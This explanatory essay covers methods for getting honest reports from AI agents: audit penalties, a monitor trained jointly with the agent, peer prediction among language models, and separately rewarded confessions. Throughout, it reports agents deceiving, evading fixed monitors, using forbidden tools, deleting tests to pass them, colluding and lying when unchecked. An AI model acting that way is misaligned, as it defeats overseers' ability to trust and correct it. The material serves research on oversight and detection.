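Often the designer can check whether a report is true but lacks the resources to check every one. Suppose a contractor gains 10 by falsely reporting that a job is finished. The client inspects 20% of jobs at random, and an inspection exposes a false report 80% of the time, so a false report has a 16% chance of being exposed. If the contractor keeps the 10 even when exposed, a lie earns 10 − 0.16F on average, where F is the penalty. Lying is unprofitable only if F is above 62.5. If the client also takes back the 10, a penalty above 52.5 is enough.

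Inspections also condemn some honest contractors. Suppose an inspector wrongly rejects 5% of finished jobs. Honesty then costs 0.2 × 0.05 × F = 0.01F on average, so the penalty has to be above 10/0.15, or 66.7. In general, if the gain is kept, the penalty must satisfy

F > G / [a(d − f)],

where G is the gain from lying, a is the share of reports audited, d is the chance that an audit exposes a lie, and f is the chance that it condemns an honest report. If d and f are equal, no penalty works.

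At a penalty of 66.7, an honest contractor loses 0.67 per job on average. Auditing less often doesn't reduce this loss. If the client inspects only 10% of jobs, it needs a penalty of 133, and the average loss is still 0.67 because fewer honest contractors are fined but each pays more. More accurate audits do reduce the loss. If f falls from 5% to 1%, the required penalty falls to about 63 and the honest contractor's average loss to 0.13.

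Most accusations can be wrong even when the audits are fairly accurate. If 20 of 1,000 contractors lie, the client on average exposes 3.2 of them and wrongly accuses 9.8 honest contractors. About three quarters of the accused are innocent, and this share rises as fewer contractors lie. A second check before the penalty is therefore worth its cost if it doesn't let many liars escape.

Penalties also have practical limits. If a contractor can lose at most 50, the client has to inspect at least 27% of jobs. A learning agent may take time to respond to the average penalty. After ten lies, it still has a 17% chance of never having paid the penalty, so it may conclude for a while that lying is profitable. An agent that can tell which jobs the client will inspect can report honestly on those and lie about the rest.

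A designer can check an audit scheme by inserting reports already known to be true or false and using them to measure d and f. The designer can then measure how often the agent lies when it believes nobody will check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a similar test on models from OpenAI's o3 line. The researchers trained models to believe either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. When a late version of the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, its rate of breaking promises dropped sharply to 9%. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by reporting falsified numbers, its behavior also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. An audit that produces this kind of honesty protects only the reports that the model expects someone to grade.

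### Training a monitor against the agent

Having software read an agent's full record costs less than having a person do it, so a developer may be able to inspect every job. But penalising visible signs of deception can reward an agent for hiding them, and an agent can learn to evade a monitor that never changes. Li and colleagues found that deception under a fixed monitor fell at first, then rose sharply as agents discovered wording that got past it. A stricter monitor stopped the agents from learning the task.

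Their remedy is to train the monitor along with the agent, in a game with three parts.

1. The agent does the job. An evaluator who sees only part of the record rates it.
2. The monitor reads the whole record. It either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none.
3. A fixed verifier scores the monitor's claim. The score is +c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, including a false accusation or a missed deception.

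The monitor's payoff is the verifier's score V. The agent's payoff is its rating minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Working backwards gives the best strategies. For each possible record, the monitor picks the claim that scores highest. The agent chooses how to behave, knowing what the monitor will do.

With a perfect verifier, Li and colleagues prove that both sides are honest in every such equilibrium if an honest policy is among the truly best ones and, for every deceptive policy,

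λ × (average score of the monitor's best claim) > e(deceptive) − e(honest),

where e is the evaluator's error in the policy's favour, as in the earlier analysis of cover-ups. There, the evaluator overrated the cover-up by 0.4 and rated the honest policy correctly. If c is 1 and every job under the cover-up contains a deception, a λ above 0.4 satisfies the condition. In fact 0.2 would be enough, because the cover-up's rating was only 0.2 higher. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the true value that the cover-up loses.

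The verifier can make small errors and still score correct claims higher on average than incorrect ones. Let ε be the largest gap between its average score for any claim and the correct score, and suppose a correct claim should score at least c more than an incorrect one. Errors can lower the correct claim's score by ε and raise the incorrect claim's by ε, so the correct claim still scores higher as long as ε is below c/2. Errors also mean that the penalty has to be larger. If c is 1 and ε is 0.4, the monitor may score as little as 0.6 for exposing a deception, and honest work may be penalized by as much as 0.4. The difference may then be only 0.2, so λ has to be above 2 in the cover-up example instead of 0.4.

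Li and colleagues built the verifier from a language model, Qwen3-8B, and ordinary software checks. The monitor has to quote the suspect behaviour and the evidence against it, and the software rejects any quotation that isn't in the record. The verifier then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. The researchers replaced negative scores with zero when calculating the agent's penalty. Otherwise the agent would have gained whenever the monitor made a bad accusation, and could have learned to provoke bad accusations. They updated the monitor several times for each update of the agent, so that the monitor could keep up.

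### Results of the game

The researchers tested three small models. In role-playing, the agent had made a mistake or pursued a hidden goal, and a user then asked about it. In search and shopping, the agent could use forbidden tools that made the job easier. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already made each agent's starting version deceptive or prone to using the forbidden tools. The table compares that version with three remedies: a fixed monitor, the new design with an untrained monitor, and the full game.

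| Task and model | Ordinary training | Fixed monitor | Untrained monitor | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, deception: Gemma-3-4B | 93.4% | 86.7% | 60.4% | **6.3%** |
| Role-playing, deception: Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 80.0% | 22.4% | **9.4%** |
| Role-playing, deception: Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 80.1% | 96.6% | **7.2%** |
| Search, success by permitted means: Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 0% | 21.3% | **38.2%** |
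| Search, success by permitted means: Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | **46.8%** |
| Search, success by permitted means: Qwen3-8B | 0% | 35.1% | 37.6% | **47.4%** |
| Shopping, success by permitted means: Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 17.2% | 0% | **67.2%** |
| Shopping, success by permitted means: Qwen3-4B | 1.6% | 15.6% | 14.1% | **79.7%** |
| Shopping, success by permitted means: Qwen3-8B | 0% | 76.6% | 80.5% | **85.9%** |

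The full game did best in all nine rows. A weaker monitor, with three billion parameters, controlled the 8B agent about as well, with deception in role-playing at 5.6%. This is encouraging for developers who have to supervise a model stronger than any they trust. But the advantage was smaller for the largest agent, and in shopping the 5.4-point gain over the untrained monitor is within the margin of error.

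The search and shopping figures measure obedience more than honesty. After ordinary training, agents used the forbidden search tool in nearly every case, but they disguised its results as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15%. Role-playing tests deception better. In that setting, the 8B model confessed 87% of the time after ordinary training, but it presented deliberate harm as an accident in 62% of cases. The game reduced that share to 10%. Confessing also lowered the agents' scores from the reward model, which rated all three below their ordinarily trained versions.

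The experiments support the claim that the verifier has to be reliable. When the researchers removed the check on quotations, the verifier approved half of the false accusations, and the agent kept using the forbidden tool almost every time. The agent also kept using it when they stopped the verifier from reasoning before it answered, which made the verifier reject 87% of valid accusations. Each mistake moves the score by as much as 2c, so the limit of c/2 corresponds to an error rate of 25%. The four designs that worked all had lower rates, though one reached 24%. But these are average rates, while the theorem limits the worst error on any record, so an agent can still gain by finding a kind of lie that the verifier nearly always misses.

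Li and colleagues tested only agents of four to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and they say convergence in practice remains an open problem. The method fails if the agent can act outside the record the monitor reads. To look for weaknesses, a developer could freeze the trained monitor, train a new agent against it, and check that agent's reports against facts withheld from both the monitor and the verifier. If deception returns, the monitor learned to catch only the old agent's lies.

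### Comparing reports when nothing can be checked

When no known answer is available to check reports against, the designer can use peer prediction, which the earlier charge on two competing firms resembled. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) describe two reporters, Alice and Bob, who each get a signal about every item in a series.

Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a signal that is "good" or "bad" with equal probability, and their signals agree 80% of the time. Under a simple rule that pays each of them 1 whenever their reports match, they can earn 1 every time by always reporting "good", while honest reports earn an average of 0.8. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early peer prediction mechanisms had such uninformative equilibria, which paid more than honesty.

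A rule called *correlated agreement* pays Alice 1 if her report matches Bob's on the same item, and subtracts 1 if it matches Bob's report on the previous item. Honest reports match 80% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.3 on average. Calling everything "good" now earns nothing on average, because the reports match as often on different items as on the same one.

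| What the reporters do | Alice's pay for matching | Alice's pay under correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bob is honest, Alice always reverses her signal | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Bob is honest, Alice always says "good" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 0 |
| Both always reverse their signals | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Both say "good" on odd-numbered items and "bad" on even ones | 1 | 1 |

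Two problems remain. Reversed reports earn as much as honest ones, because payment depends only on whether reports match. To tell the two apart, the designer needs outside information, such as a few items of known quality. More seriously, the last row shows that reporters can earn more than three times the honest payment by following a pattern unrelated to the items. If the designer instead compares Alice's report with Bob's report on a different, randomly chosen item, the pattern still earns 0.5.

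Learning doesn't rule out such collusion. Alice has no regret in the last row, since honesty or any other fixed strategy would earn her nothing against Bob's pattern. Feng and colleagues prove that for any peer prediction mechanism based on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret algorithms fail to lead to truthful reporting. They also show that under correlated agreement with two possible signals, both agents end up honest or both reverse their signals if their choices depend only on the total reward each strategy has earned so far, and if they favour the best strategy strongly enough. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate bases its choices on total reward in this way. To tell which result applies, a designer has to know how the agents learn and whether they can coordinate.

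### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to free-form answers, which rarely match word for word. A third model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after reading another's. The second participant, the *source*, scores

ln(probability after reading the source's answer) − ln(probability before).

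The source's answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if it raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, and about −0.69 if it lowers the estimate to 10%. A source that understands the problem can help the expert predict both right answers and likely mistakes.

If all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Models trained on different data won't share these beliefs exactly, but Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population. Both theorems cover a participant who lies alone.

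In one training experiment, researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters and no answer key. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using a language model as a judge instead worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters. A judge has to recognise a good answer itself, whereas the expert can learn from the other participants.

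Qiu and colleagues conclude that small experts resist deception better as the participants get larger, but their detailed results are less regular. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. The honest copy scored higher 80% of the time with a 0.36B expert and 3B participants, but only 44% of the time, worse than chance, with a 3B expert and 7B participants from the same family. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

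Collusion is a problem here too. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7B expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. A much smaller expert was more resistant to deception, though results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes without colluding, and a method that rewards predictability can reward those mistakes as if they were knowledge.

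A designer should include some questions with known answers and raise the number of deceptive participants until honest answers stop scoring higher than deceptive ones. The designer has to run this test separately for each subject. If the method fails on the known questions, the designer has no reason to trust it on the others.

Another approach would be to use payments to make agents reveal their goals. *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents*, an undated research note, describes a hypothetical setting in which several chatbots bid to choose the next message in a conversation, with payments modelled on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Some of the chatbots might aim to mislead the user. The note leaves open whether any bidding rule would make it best for each chatbot to state its true value for every message.

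### Rewarding confessions separately

A developer can also ask the agent what it did. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and others at OpenAI, 2025) proposes training a model to produce a second report, called a confession, after its main answer. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the main answer.

Suppose a model is told to make a program pass its tests, but it deletes the tests instead. The grader doesn't notice and gives the model a reward of 1. The developer then asks the model whether it followed the instructions, and gives a reward of 0.5 for an honest reply. In the table, we assume that the developer can recognise a false denial.

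| | Admission cancels the reward for the task | Rewards are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model admits deleting the tests | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 = **1.5** |
| Model denies it | **1** + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

If the model loses its task reward by admitting the truth about the tests, lying about them gains it 0.5. Separating the reward for the task from the reward for the report reduces G, the gain from a denial in the audit formula, to zero. Even an occasional penalty for a false denial then makes honesty the better choice for the model.

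Separation doesn't discourage cheating. If an honest attempt at the program would have earned 0.6, deleting the tests still earns 0.4 more. Confessions help the developer find the problem, but fixing it takes other changes. If the developer uses confessions to reduce the model's later rewards, the model again loses reward by confessing. A model that values future reward could then learn to hide its cheating, like the buyer who refused a good price to get a better one later.

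The developer still needs some way to judge confessions. If it rewards any plausible statement, the model can claim to have followed every instruction, and if it rewards every admission, the model can confess to things it didn't do. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a false confession in a related method, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" and then questions the student about hidden goals. A control student with a harmless teacher still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximising engagement and data collection. Nobody had trained such a goal into the teacher, and the details came largely from the wording of the question. A test of confessions therefore needs to include models that have nothing to confess as well as models that do.

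Models may also learn to confess by practising on small mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual errors and admit them when asked. They then gave it a hidden objective alongside an ordinary task. When questioned, the model tended to describe the objective honestly, despite instructions to conceal it. Because the training used examples of honest admission instead of a separate reward, the result shows that the habit can spread to new situations, but not that separating rewards causes this.

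Li and colleagues note a general limit of confession training: a model can't confess to a fault it hasn't noticed. To distinguish unnoticed faults from concealment, a developer can plant known violations, ask the model for a confession, and then show it the same record in a new conversation. If the model recognises a violation in the new conversation that it left out of its confession, it may have concealed it. If it misses the violation both times, more reward for honesty is unlikely to help, and the developer needs another way to check the work.
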